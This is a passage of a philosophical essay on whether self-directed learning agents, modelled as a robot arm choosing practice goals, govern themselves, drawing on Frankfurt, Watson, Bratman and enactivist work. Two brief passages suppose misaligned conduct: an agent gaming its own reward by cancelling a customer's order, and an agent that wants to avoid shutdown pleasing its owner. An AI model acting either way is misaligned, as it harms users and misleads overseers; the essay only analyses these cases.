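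An agent that writes its own achievement function also risks giving itself a goal it did not mean to set. If the challenger's code tests only whether the customer has one fewer order, the executor can earn its reward by cancelling the expensive order. It will then learn to pursue what the code tests, whatever the written task says.

The challenger decides which tasks to write, but the designers still set the selection criterion. They tell it to construct a viable task because practice on invented tasks may improve performance on real ones. They acknowledge that the two kinds of task may not match exactly, but they expect the training to help if both draw on the same skills.

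When designers stop specifying a component themselves, it can also be unclear whether the agent or something else has taken it over. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds and improves itself with the help of Gemini, Google's language model, which creates the tasks and scores the attempts. The paper suggests that the agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks forever, which is true only if Gemini counts as part of the agent. Otherwise, Gemini is like a piano teacher who chooses a pupil's exercises, and the agent's goal space grows because Gemini keeps adding to it.

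Even when the language model is the agent, its ideas about what someone might do come from human writing. Teodorescu and colleagues describe the knowledge in a pretrained language model as culturally accumulated common sense. This need not count against the agent, since people also get most of their ideas from their culture. But it means that a wide goal space is not evidence that the agent extended it.

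### A million useless goals

Suppose a designer adds a million families of goals to the arm's goal space, each about moving a particular cube in some other building. The arm can represent these goals and check whether it has reached them, but it always fails, so it never measures any progress on them. Its goal space is about 250,000 times larger, but it has no more control over what it does than before.

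The arm is worse off. With the sampler from *CURIOUS* and a random share of 0.2, it would spend nearly a fifth of its practice on cubes it can never touch. It also picks families at random for its self-tests, so 300 tests of pushing would now take about three billion episodes, and it could no longer measure where it was improving.

The IMAGINE experiments support the same conclusion on a small scale. When the experimenters added random strings of words to the imagined goals, roughly doubling the number of useless ones, success on the held-back goals was no longer significantly better than without imagination. When they instead removed half of the imagined goals at random, the benefit remained. Teodorescu and colleagues likewise warn that an agent with limited training time must concentrate on part of a very large goal space. One can address this problem by shrinking the space or improving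 the sampler.

Extra options can be just as irrelevant to people. Wall describes a man who organises his life around family farming until market pressures drive such farms out of business. He may no longer have an adequate range of options, even if there are many vacancies in other trades, because adequacy depends on whether his options include the ones his own plans require.

Someone could object that options can matter even if a person would never take them. A bookkeeper who could easily steal but never would shows an honesty that she could not show if every drawer were locked. Raz denies that bad options add to the value of autonomy, but *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that his claim is too strong. Even if the objection is right, it doesn't apply to the arm. The bookkeeper's refusal matters because it expresses her standards, whereas the arm ignores the distant cubes because a formula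 chosen by a designer returns zero.

### A small space and a standard of one's own

Suppose an arm can never add to its four original families of goals, but ranks them by a standard that is its own, whatever that requires. If an agent must be able to extend its goal space to govern itself, this arm does not govern itself.

Harry Frankfurt's "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969) suggests otherwise. Frankfurt imagines that Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is able to make him do it. Black would rather not interfere, so he will step in only if Jones is about to decide against the action. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black's readiness to step in played no part in what he did. Similarly, if the arm would never want anything beyond its four families,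 the limits of its small goal space don't explain any of its choices.

But Frankfurt's argument concerns responsibility for a particular act, and autonomy may require more. Wall treats autonomy as something people realise over a whole life or much of it. He also imagines someone who deliberates among several options, picks the best, and then discovers that it was the only one she really had. She may be responsible for her choice, but she can reasonably feel that it lacked something. For Wall, autonomy also depends on what she could have done if she had decided differently.

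Wall does not conclude that more options are always better. He points out that people have an interest in being able to close off some of their future options, for instance by marrying. An agent that gave up goals in this way would have a small goal space by its own decision, unlike an agent whose designer gave it only four goals.

Whether the limit matters for a particular agent seems to depend on which goals its standard would favour. If the arm's standard is to keep the table tidy, and its four families cover everything that tidying involves, then by Frankfurt's argument the limit doesn't matter, because adding the drawer would change nothing. But if its standard is learning progress, the arm should practise opening the drawer, because it cannot yet do so on purpose and could learn to. The limit then keeps the arm from following its own standard, and the arm can't discover this because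 it cannot represent the missing goal.

In cases like the drawer, extending the goal space removes an obstacle to self-government, much as a rope would for the man in the pit. The rope would let him act on his views about how to live without giving him those views. IMAGINE shows that an agent can extend its goal space without having any standard of worth. It draws from its known and imagined goals with equal probability and never favors a goal for being more worth pursuing. Colas and colleagues suggest that learning progress could help it focus on goals it can learn from.

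Besides removing an obstacle, extending the goal space could let an agent change its own standard of worth, if the new goals concerned the agent itself. The survey discusses "learning goals", which are about what the agent knows, such as learning about knitting in order to make a friend a pullover. An agent might also form the goal of giving learning progress less weight in its choices. If it could carry out that goal, it would have changed its own standard, which no arm with four fixed families of goals can do. But the agent would first have to select this goal, and if it sampled goals by learning progress, it would favour this one only if its competence at it was changing.

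## The view that the agent must own the standard of worth

On this view, an agent determines its own goals only if it judges whether they are worth pursuing by its own standard. The goal space and the sampler merely serve that standard. Even if an arm that selects goals by learning progress aimed to give learning progress less weight, it would have picked that aim by learning progress, which suggests that the selection criterion is the part that matters. This view comes close to Totschnig's Kantian test of whether an agent gives itself the law.

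### Swapping the criterion

Suppose an engineer changes only the robot arm's criterion. The arm keeps its four families of goals, its latest success rates and its random share of 0.2, but a family's weight now depends on how close its success rate is to 50% instead of how fast that rate is changing. For a success rate c, the weight is 4c(1 − c), which is 1 when the arm succeeds half the time and 0 when it always or never succeeds.

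| Family | Latest success rate | 4c(1 − c) | New probability | Probability under learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pushing | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Stacking | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Lamp | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The lamp moves from last place to first, and more training makes this worse. If the arm's success rate rose to 0.96 for reaching, pushing and stacking, each would have a weight of about 0.15, while the lamp's weight would stay at 1. The arm would then spend about 60% of its attempts on the lamp, which it can't learn to control.

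Changing the rest of the sampler has no comparable effect. An arm that always took the top-ranked family, instead of choosing in proportion to the weights, would push cubes all day under the old criterion and wave at the lamp all day under the new one. The rest of the sampler determines how strictly the arm follows the ranking set by the criterion. Adding a drawer to the goal space would add one more item to rank by the same criterion.

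The criterion has a special status because it determines what counts as a mistake. Its influence on behaviour isn't enough to give it that status, since a flat battery would also change what the arm does. When noise in the success rates makes the arm practise the lamp too often, the sampler is working badly, because the lamp offers no learning progress. A goal space without the drawer is defective by the same standard. But if the engineer replaced the criterion with one that favoured the lamp, the arm would treat the lamp as its best goal, and nothing in the arm would register the change as an error.

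### The criteria in use

Designers have tried many criteria, and each fails differently. Learning progress works less well once there is little left to learn, because the measured differences are then all noise, which is largest for success rates near one half. If the other three families had success rates of 0.96, an arm with test windows of 300 attempts would spend about two fifths of its practice on the lamp even under learning progress. Researchers chose the measure partly because of psychology. Colas and colleagues list novelty, surprise and learning progress among the experiences that people seem to explore for their own sake.

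Measuring intermediate difficulty takes only one window of tests, rather than the two needed for learning progress, but this standard fails on the lamp. The designer also has to decide which success rate counts as intermediate, because nothing in the arm's experience favours 50% over 30%.

Novelty measures how rarely the agent has met an outcome. A simple version gives an outcome a bonus of 1/√n after n visits. This works well for the lamp, whose two states soon become familiar. A television showing static would be more of a problem, since its pattern of dots almost never repeats. Measures of surprise, which reward prediction errors, fail even on the lamp, because the arm can never learn to predict it. Novelty depends heavily on how the designer describes outcomes. If the description includes every pixel of a camera image, each flicker of the television is a new outcome, but if it includes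 only the positions of the cubes, the television has no effect.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005), measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. It is the largest mutual information I(A; S′) between an action A and a later sensor state S′ that the agent could achieve by any way of choosing actions. If an agent can reliably bring about n distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ n bits. An arm that followed this criterion would keep the cubes within reach and ignore the lamp, which it can't control. But the measure ignores how important the outcomes are. It assigns six bits to a panel of 64 keys that each light a different bulb, and only one bit to a switch that opens or locks the only door. The designer chooses the sensors and how far ahead to look, though empowerment depends more on the agent's own body than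 the other criteria do.

All four measures can give high scores to endless trivial variations on a skill the agent already has. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues tried to avoid this in *OMNI* (2023), short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness". Their system uses learning progress to find tasks the agent can learn, and it also gives a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to pick out interesting ones among the rest. The system gives almost no weight to tasks the model classes as boring, such as collecting a few more of the same material. In simulated worlds, agents trained this way learned more than agents that followed learning progress alone or chose tasks at random.

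OMNI's standard comes from the people whose writing trained the language model, and from the experimenters who wrote the prompt. It works because people have written a great deal about what they find interesting. This reliance on human writing is also its likely weak point, since a machine with an unusual body or environment might have worthwhile things to learn that nobody has written about.

The designers bring back their own standard when they judge the results. Colas and colleagues accept that people want these agents to behave in ways that people find interesting. Even the more objective tests depend on the experimenter's opinion of which interactions to count and which held-out goals are relevant.

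So outsiders supplied all of these criteria. But Colas and colleagues trace human curiosity to natural selection for reproductive success, which is also an outside source, so it is a separate question whether a designer's standard could become the agent's own. The best-known philosophical accounts of self-government set aside where an agent's motives come from and describe how the agent must relate to them.

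### Frankfurt on wanting to want

Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, but a person can want to have a desire without wanting it to be her will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them. He doesn't want to take the drug, so he doesn't want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt calls the desire that a particular desire be one's will a second-order volition, and he gives it more importance than other second-order desires.

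Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts who both always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Because he sides with that desire, he can say that the craving moves him against his will, although the craving is literally his. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which should prevail. Although a wanton can reason carefully about how to get what he wants, he doesn't care which of his inclinations is the strongest.

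To satisfy Frankfurt, an agent would need to represent its motives and have a preference about which of them should move it. To have a free will, it would also need to be able to make its motives match that preference. The arm arguably has part of this structure already, because its goals resemble first-order desires and its criterion affects which of them moves it. Frankfurt also allows second-order volitions to be capricious and to have any basis.

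But the arm has no stake in the outcome. If a fault made it pursue the lamp whatever the sampler picked, it would not struggle as the unwilling addict does against his craving. It would record its results on the lamp, calculate a learning progress of about zero, and carry on. At best, then, it is a wanton. Frankfurt puts all animals with desires and all very young children in this class, so autotelic agents would belong to the same class as the toddlers on whom some designers model them.

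Agent57 is a more difficult case. This game-playing algorithm pursues a mixture of game score and curiosity. Before each training episode it selects how much weight to give curiosity, favouring whichever balance has recently produced the highest game scores. It therefore adjusts its own motives, and Frankfurt's definition might count this as a second-order volition, since he places no restriction on the grounds for one. But even if Agent57 qualifies, it is hard to see what the second level adds, because the adjustments are still determined by the game score, which the designers chose.

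### Watson on valuing

Gary Watson makes a similar complaint about people in "Free Agency" (1975). He argues that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so to add them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, but he might also want to be the kind of person who gives in to cravings. If he did not care which of these second-order desires prevailed, he would be a wanton at that level.

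Frankfurt anticipated that someone could keep asking about higher levels of desire. He replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a desire. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work has no need to ask whether he wants to want this. Watson objects that if being decisive just means refusing to go up another level, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means something more, then the commitment makes the desire the person's own, and the levels are unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. This stops the regress because an absence needs no further desire to support it. As a test for machines, however, it is far too easy, since the arm passes only because it has no capacity to resist its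 criterion.

Watson proposes that people have two sources of motivation, their desires and their values, and that only their values express their standpoint. For example, a mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no value at all in drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. A person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as defining a good and defensible life. He acts freely when these values determine what he does, and unfreely when some other motive overrides them.

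The difference lies in the source of a motive, so the same behaviour can come from either. Watson contrasts two celibate men. One thinks sex has some value but that another life would be more fulfilling, and the other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Only the first believes he is giving something up. Watson also denies that a person values everything he has learned to call good. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still shrink from it after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married.

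Watson explains his view with an example from decision theory that fits the arm well. A rational agent assigns an initial value to each possible outcome, combines these values with probabilities, and picks the action with the highest expected value. In the picture Watson takes from Hume, reason only calculates, and the initial values come from elsewhere. In the picture he takes from Plato, reason also judges what is valuable and how much. The arm's sampler only calculates, as in Hume's picture, and its initial values come from the engineer.

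The arm's ranking of goals never conflicts with its motivation, which seems to be another advantage over people, but this doesn't show that the ranking is a judgement of worth. Watson notes that the conflict is also absent in God, as traditionally conceived, who is perfectly free because he is moved only by his judgement of what is good, and in animals, which are moved only by appetite and passion and have no values for these to defeat. By Watson's definition the arm's ranking is not a judgement of worth, because the arm has no view of what makes progress worth having and could not defend one.

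Charles Taylor, in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), suggests another way to tell the difference. An agent that weighs desires only by convenience sets one aside when it interferes with something the agent wants more. A person can also reject a desire because it is base or cowardly, even if satisfying it wouldn't interfere with anything else she wants. The arm neglects reaching only because its practice time is limited. With a second arm and unlimited time, it would practise everything, including the lamp.

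OMNI looks more promising by Watson's standard, since its language model can produce a verdict in evaluative words and give reasons for it. But Watson points out that someone may repeat that divorce is wicked because of their upbringing. The model similarly reproduces what people find interesting, which doesn't show that it has judged the matter for itself. OMNI's learner also has no part in the verdict, since it trains on whatever tasks the language model and the progress measure select.

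### Bratman on policies

Michael Bratman agrees with Watson that no level in a hierarchy of desires has a special claim to represent the person, but he thinks plans can. According to a review of his essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, intentions connect different times in a person's life. A plan for tomorrow refers to the same person who will carry it out. On a broadly Lockean theory of identity, such connections help make her one person over time, so when her plans control her desires, it makes sense to say that she controls them.

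The plans that matter most here are what Bratman calls self-governing policies, which are general commitments about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. For instance, someone might have a policy of giving no weight to her desire for revenge. The policy can shape her reasoning without her thinking about it, so she doesn't have to examine her motives each time.

The arm comes closest to satisfying this account. Its criterion is general and lasts as long as the arm runs. It also assigns weights to considerations, since it counts changes in competence but not the level of competence. But a policy is a kind of intention, which a person adopts, fits other plans around and can reconsider. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, notes that policies in Bratman's sense are subject to rational demands such as consistency. If someone has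 a policy of ignoring revenge and another of never letting an insult pass, she has a reason to revise one of them. The arm has no way to treat anything as a reason to revise its formula.

The arm also draws a new goal for every episode without regard to any plan it made before, so its goals lack the continuity that Bratman (2017) describes in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*. Bratman discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If the man decides to stay and later, without new reasons, decides to fight, each decision follows something he values, so he may govern himself both times. But the switch breaks the continuity of his plans, and Bratman thinks he governs himself less over time than if he had stuck to his first decision.

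Bratman allows that continuity at a higher level can partly make up for this. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law still follows her plan to earn a degree. In the arm, only the criterion provides continuity of this kind, and it can help only if it is one of the arm's plans. Controlling one's behaviour over time is not enough for self-governance. Ulysses controls his by having himself tied to the mast, but Bratman denies that he governs himself while the sirens are singing.

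A designer could give an agent more of the structure Bratman has in mind. The agent might adopt a rule of restoring lost skills before learning new ones, follow it for a thousand episodes, plan its practice around it, and drop it if the results were bad. This would be a real difference from the arm, but the agent would need a further standard to judge the results.

Even in people, a policy about how much weight to give things may not be a standard of worth. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children matters more than that of her own child, but has a policy of giving her own child more weight. Bratman wants to count this policy as valuing her child more. The reviewer asks why the policy isn't irrational, given what she believes. If it can be both rational and her own, she may govern herself by a standard that differs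 from her view of what is best.

### Acting against one's own judgement

Nomy Arpaly also challenges the link between self-government and considered judgement. In "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000), she argues that doing something one believes one shouldn't is not always irrational. *acting rationally* (2019) recounts her example of Emily, who is doing a PhD in chemistry and judges that she should continue, but feels dissatisfied and unmotivated. In Arpaly's version, these feelings respond to good reasons for leaving that Emily overlooks when she deliberates. If she quits while still believing that she ought to stay, her action may make more sense than her judgement.

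Arpaly's conclusion concerns rationality. It becomes an objection about self-government only if we add that leaving was fully Emily's own act, and that her restlessness wasn't an outside force like the addict's craving. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues for a view that would support this addition. On that view, a person is autonomous when her actions come from her substantive commitments, and no procedure of rational reflection makes her autonomous. If Emily cares about the life she is missing, her leaving can express who she is better than her official opinion does.

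One reply is that Emily has two judgements and follows one of them. Jeff Sebo argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) that a person can make two best judgements at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and can rationally act on the less comprehensive one. Sebo's account seems to fit someone who skips work for a film better than it fits Emily, because her feelings reflect something that her considered judgement leaves out. It also requires her to have formed a judgement in favour of leaving, but Arpaly's story works just as well if she hasn't.

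Watson has a better reply, because he ties values to what a person would say in a cool moment and without self-deception. Emily may be repeating what her family always expected of her, in which case her belief that she ought to stay resembles the learned horror of divorce. But if people can be so wrong about their own values, what an agent says about its standard is weak evidence of what the standard is.

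Arpaly does not advise anyone to act against her best judgement. A person deciding what to do has no better guide, and if Emily came to see that her reasons were good, her best judgement would change. The example shows that reflection can miss what a person cares about. It does not refute the idea that a person's action is her own because it fits some standard of hers.

This weakens one argument against the arm. If Emily can govern herself without endorsing what she does, the arm's inability to reflect on its criterion isn't enough to show that it can't govern itself. But the arm has nothing like Emily's restlessness when the engineer swaps its criterion. Her feelings respond to many facts about her life, and they persist when her official judgement goes against them. After the swap, the arm would keep no attachment to learning progress that could make it uneasy about the lamp.

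An agent can also have its own standard without acting on it. The unwilling addict has his own standard on both Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts, but he takes the drug anyway. Watson therefore requires a free agent to be able to translate its values into action. If a future arm satisfied every account of ownership but its sampler still picked among the four families at random, it would spend a quarter of its attempts on the lamp despite judging it worthless.

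## The view that no single component settles the matter

An agent could own its standard of worth and still not act on it, so owning a single component can't be enough. Some writers go further and argue that the answer doesn't lie in the components at all. One view is that an agent is autonomous because of how its processes keep one another going. Another is that its autonomy depends on whether anyone else retains authority over it.

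### Systems that keep themselves going

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) take living things as the clearest example of autonomy. They define an autonomous system as one whose processes "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions".

Identity here means two properties that go together, operational closure and self-distinction. A system is operationally closed if each of its processes depends on at least one of the others. In an autocatalytic cycle, for instance, one reaction produces a substance that a second needs, the second supplies a third, and the third supplies the first. The cycle still needs raw materials from outside, but no reaction in it could keep going without the rest. Self-distinction means that closure also determines which reactions belong to the cycle and which merely happen nearby. In its stronger form, the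 system actively maintains the difference between itself and its surroundings. Conditions are precarious if the processes would each run down without the others, even in the same physical surroundings.

A living cell meets the whole definition. Its metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane holds in the chemicals the metabolism needs, and neither would last without the other. The robot arm comes closest to meeting it with its skills, which the sampler helps sustain by sending the arm back to practise whatever it is losing. But the skills do nothing to sustain the sampler. If the arm forgot everything it had learned, the formula for learning progress would stay in its memory as the engineer wrote it.

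Di Paolo and Iizuka think closure matters because of where a system's limits come from. If a designer completely fixes a system's organisation, the system will eventually reach a limit set by the design, even if it can change its behaviour with experience. For the arm, that limit is the formula. If the engineer let the arm choose between several formulas, the limit would be the rule for choosing. A system can avoid this only if its own activity partly determines its limits. Froese and Di Paolo call this constitutive autonomy and distinguish it from behavioural autonomy, which concerns only what a system can do without outside control.

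### An agent that gives itself instructions

Di Paolo and Iizuka built one of their two simulated agents to show how not to model autonomy. They started from experiments by Randall Beer in which an agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it. Its sensors feed a small neural network that sets its speed. Artificial evolution shapes the network by testing many variants, keeping the best and varying them again.

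In Beer's version, the agent learns to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Di Paolo and Iizuka added an input to the network that could reverse the task, so that the agent had to catch circles when the input was 0 and diamonds when it was 1. They also let the agent widen or narrow the angle of its sensors, which helped a good deal. The best agents succeeded at either task over 85% of the time across a fairly large range of object sizes.

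The experimenters then stopped giving instructions and connected the extra input to a hand-designed circuit of two neurons. The circuit oscillates when nothing is in view. When an object appears, the circuit settles at high or low activity, depending on where it is in its cycle, and that level serves as the instruction. The agent now sometimes chases a circle and sometimes avoids one. Its choice depends on its internal state and on where and when the object falls. Di Paolo and Iizuka remark that an observer might call it "capricious".

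This agent has operational independence, since nobody tells it what to catch while it runs, but Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that it is autonomous. They point out that the circuit could just as well be in another room, steering the agent by remote control, so it has only taken over the role of a human controller. They think the same problem would arise with a more sophisticated module, or with one spread inseparably through the whole network. This is what they mean by saying that autonomy is not a function. A designer can add the ability to choose goals to a system, but autonomy depends on how the whole system is organised and reorganises itself.

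The better objection to the oscillating circuit is that the rest of the agent does nothing to maintain or change it, and that it would work the same way if attached to a different machine. The comparison to a remote control suggests that the problem is distance, but it can't be. In Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978), surgeons remove the narrator's brain and connect it to his body by radio, and this doesn't make his brain an outside controller.

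The circuit is also easy to criticize because its choices reflect nothing the agent has learned. The sampler in *CURIOUS* responds to the arm's own record. Di Paolo and Iizuka don't test anything like it, but they assert that sophistication makes no difference. The *MAGELLAN* experiments give this claim some support, since the agent lost no skills when its sampler was swapped.

### Preferences without a module that chooses

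Di Paolo and Iizuka recommend as a better model an agent with no part that issues instructions. The agent, from their companion study *Toward Spinozist Robotics* (Iizuka and Di Paolo, 2007), is a simulated wheeled robot with one pair of sensors for lights of type A and another for lights of type B. It can approach either light, and the experimenters tested whether it would develop a preference that lasted for some time and then changed.

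They used homeostatic plasticity, a mechanism that changes the connections in the network whenever its activity leaves certain bounds. Each neuron has two bands of firing rates, one associated with light A and the other with light B. As long as its rate stays within either band, the connections leading into it don't change. Once the rate leaves both bands, each incoming connection changes by

Δw = η · z · p

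Here z is the firing rate of the neuron at the other end of the connection, and η is a constant set by evolution. The factor p depends on the receiving neuron's rate. It is zero inside the bands, and outside them it pushes the rate back towards a band. The experimenters selected robots that approached light A while their neurons were in the A bands and approached light B while their neurons were in the B bands, without favouring either light.

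When both lights were present, the robot always went to one or the other. Over 100 presentations with the lights in random positions, it approached light B for the first 25, then light A for about 35, and then switched back to B. The proportion of time its neurons spent in each set of bands tended to follow these changes.

To find out how firm the preferences were, the experimenters took the robot's state at four moments in this sequence and tested each with the lights at many different angles. At presentation 20, the robot approached light B almost wherever the lights were, and at presentation 50 it almost always approached light A. But at presentations 25 and 95, its choice depended on the positions of the lights. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe this as an alternation between commitment and openness, and compare it to someone who puts down the page she is reading, hears a car horn, looks out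 of the window and notices that the garden needs work. While absorbed in the page, she would have ignored the horn.

The robot's preference results from an interaction between the network, the plasticity and the robot's movements, and it disappears when that interaction changes. Since nothing in the robot corresponds to a goal sampler, the experiment shows that an agent can switch between goals without a component that picks them.

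Di Paolo and Iizuka say that their robot is not yet autonomous, and their experiment doesn't show that its goals are its own. The experimenters fixed the bands arbitrarily, and the lights matter to the robot only because of how it was selected. Its body, sensors and pattern of connections are also stable, so very little about it is precarious. The robot has no more reason to prefer light A at presentation 50 than it had at presentation 20.

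### A web of habits

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, develop the view further by explaining how behaviour could sustain an identity of its own, in addition to the one that metabolism sustains. They start with habits, which reinforce themselves because each repetition strengthens the neural and bodily structures that make the next one likely. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that an identity appears only when many habits depend on one another, so that each can help or harm the whole network.

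On this account, a goal is a temporary tendency in the agent's whole activity, not an item stored somewhere in the agent. It directs behaviour towards an outcome and fades once the agent reaches it. Goals also serve further goals. Someone at a party who wants ginger ale may try the fridge, the pantry, a shop and a café. If none of them has it, she may settle for iced tea, since the drink was partly a way of feeling at ease with her friends.

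Barandiaran and Rama use an experiment by Jean Piaget to explain how such an agent can make mistakes. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and an infant aged 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant looks in place A again. We can tell the infant is trying to get the toy because it adjusts its movements on the way, looks to the adult when the toy isn't there, and often corrects itself after several more attempts. Barandiaran and Rama attribute the mistake to a clash between the habit of going to A and the goal of getting the toy.

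If Barandiaran and Rama are right, a mistake is a failure of coordination between activities that depend on one another, so an agent doesn't need a separate selection criterion to determine what counts as one. The arm's activities depend little on one another. When the upper cube slides off, the failure affects how often the arm will practise stacking, but it puts nothing else the arm does at risk. Barandiaran and Rama hold that a machine whose designer has assigned its goals may be goal-directed but has no purposes of its own.

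They also distinguish having purposes from what they call intentional agency. An intentional agent can reshape its own goals, for instance by committing to one and giving others less priority. The infants in Piaget's experiment have purposes but seem unable to do this when habit leads them to the wrong place. So even on this account, an agent can maintain itself and have purposes without governing itself.

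### Whether self-government needs self-maintenance

The main argument for requiring self-maintenance is that an agent's goals must matter to the agent. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, imagine asking The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits in a mood it derives from newspaper articles, why it read the newspaper. An honest answer would be that its programmer told it to. Building in curiosity doesn't help, because one can still ask why this agent should be curious instead of hiding in a dark room. For a living thing, the question can be answered without referring to a designer, because it would stop existing if it stopped looking after itself. Guckelsberger and colleagues conclude that an agent owns its goals only if they arise from its concern with maintaining its identity, though they warn that this may not be sufficient.

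This argument shows at most that self-maintenance is one way of ending the questions. A mathematician who is asked why she works on a theorem may eventually say that it is beautiful, and that answer ends the questions just as well, though it has nothing to do with survival. A hunger striker even endangers her life for a standard. A defender can reply that the striker is maintaining her identity as a person with certain convictions. But then we have to look at her convictions to find out what she is maintaining, so the convictions explain why the hunger strike is her own act, and self-maintenance adds nothing to that explanation.

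Addiction raises the opposite problem. A man's craving leads him to take a drug, and taking it renews the craving. Over the years, his friendships, routines and way of earning money may all come to depend on the drug and support his use of it. Together these habits maintain themselves, and they would break down without constant activity. A resolution to quit threatens them, yet like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he may regard the resolution as his own and the craving as alien. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the drug damages other habits that also belong to his identity. That is true of most addicts, but not of a man whose habits have all come to support his drug use, and his wish to quit seems no less his own.

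It is also unclear why the conditions must be precarious. Suppose a woman woke up with a body that needed no food and could not be injured. She would have less to worry about, but she would still have views about how to live and could act on them.

Di Paolo and Iizuka can accept some of this, because they worded their definition so that things other than metabolism can satisfy it. They think patterns of behaviour and even social interactions might be closed and precarious in the required sense. An engineer who wanted an autonomous machine would then have to create conditions in which an identity could form itself. Barandiaran and Moreno similarly trace the origin of norms to metabolism but argue that complex behaviour also requires a nervous system.

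Di Paolo and Iizuka leave open whether an identity of this kind can exist without a body that builds itself. Allowing that it can makes their view more useful to engineers, but weakens the comparison with life that made the view attractive. A cell dies if its organisation fails, whereas a robot with a sturdy body can form a new web of habits when the old one breaks up, so it is less obvious that anything was at stake for the robot.

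### Authority instead of organisation

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) counts an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate J over it (J = ∅), and as delegated otherwise, whatever its components are and however they fit together. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of someone, the principal, who authorises it and can revoke it. To be an agent at all, a system must have at least rudimentary forms of five things: standing commitments, perception of the situation, a sense of what is significant, selection within constraints, and revision through feedback.

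Ferreira works for the company Wyrde AI, and his preprint is theoretical, with no experiments. He mainly wants to specify how personal assistants should be accountable to the people they serve, which explains his interest in who may direct an agent.

Ferreira separates where an agent's goals came from, who owns the agent, and who retains authority over its pursuit of those goals. People often confuse these three facts, but in his view only the third affects whether the agent is autonomous. A self-driving car is delegated rather than autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives. An agent built with a fixed set of goals is autonomous from its first step if its builder keeps no authority over it. Ferreira gives a game-playing agent that trains against itself as an example of autonomy, whereas Covrigaru and Lindsay deny that a chess computer is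 autonomous.

It may be reasonable to ignore where goals come from. A daughter who gets most of her values from her parents can become independent of them without replacing those values, as long as they no longer have the right to decide for her.

Ferreira's account resembles Philip Pettit's account of political freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit holds that people are free when nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes all his life, but he is unfree because the master could stop him at any moment. By the same reasoning, Black's power over Jones in Frankfurt's story makes Jones unfree, even though Black never uses it.

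Ferreira is concerned with authority, whereas Pettit is concerned with power. Ferreira wants every agent, including an autonomous one, to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. He argues that this power isn't a mandate, because it doesn't entitle the owner to direct the agent. Pettit would still object if the owner could shut the agent down whenever he pleased. An agent that knew this and wanted to keep running might pursue whatever goals the owner seemed to like, even without instructions.

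Pettit also accepts some arrangements that make an agent delegated in Ferreira's sense. A lawyer acts under a mandate that her client can revoke, but she is not at his mercy if she is free to refuse the case and can easily find other work.

### An arm that nobody controls

Suppose a designer writes the arm's goal space, sampler and selection criterion, and runs it in her laboratory for a week. She then gives up all control by renouncing every claim to the arm, destroying the passwords and leaving it with a solar panel on an island that nobody visits.

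If the arm meets Ferreira's minimum for being an agent, it was a delegated agent in the laboratory and is an autonomous one on the island. Pettit's condition also holds, as far as it applies to an arm, because nobody is in a position to interfere. Di Paolo and Iizuka would say that the arm is no more autonomous than before, because its organisation still comes entirely from the design and it still does nothing to regenerate that organisation.

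The arm follows the same formula on the island as it did in the laboratory. If its goals became its own when the designer left, they did so only because her rights and powers changed. A defender can point out that a master can likewise free a slave without anything changing in the slave's mind. But the slave's release matters to him because he already had aims that the master could frustrate. The arm had no aims that the designer's authority was holding back, and giving up that authority doesn't supply any.

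A person can also have standards of his own while someone else has authority over him. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus spent his youth as a slave and began to study philosophy before he was freed. While enslaved, he was unfree by Pettit's definition, but his judgements about what was worth pursuing could be as much his own as any Roman citizen's.

The mandate account is better understood as a stronger version of operational independence. An agent can be operationally independent today even if somebody has the right to start giving it goals tomorrow. Ferreira rules out any such right. This would matter a great deal for an agent that did have its own standard of worth, because an engineer with the authority to replace that standard could end the agent's self-government whenever she chose.

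## Whether the three components can be told apart

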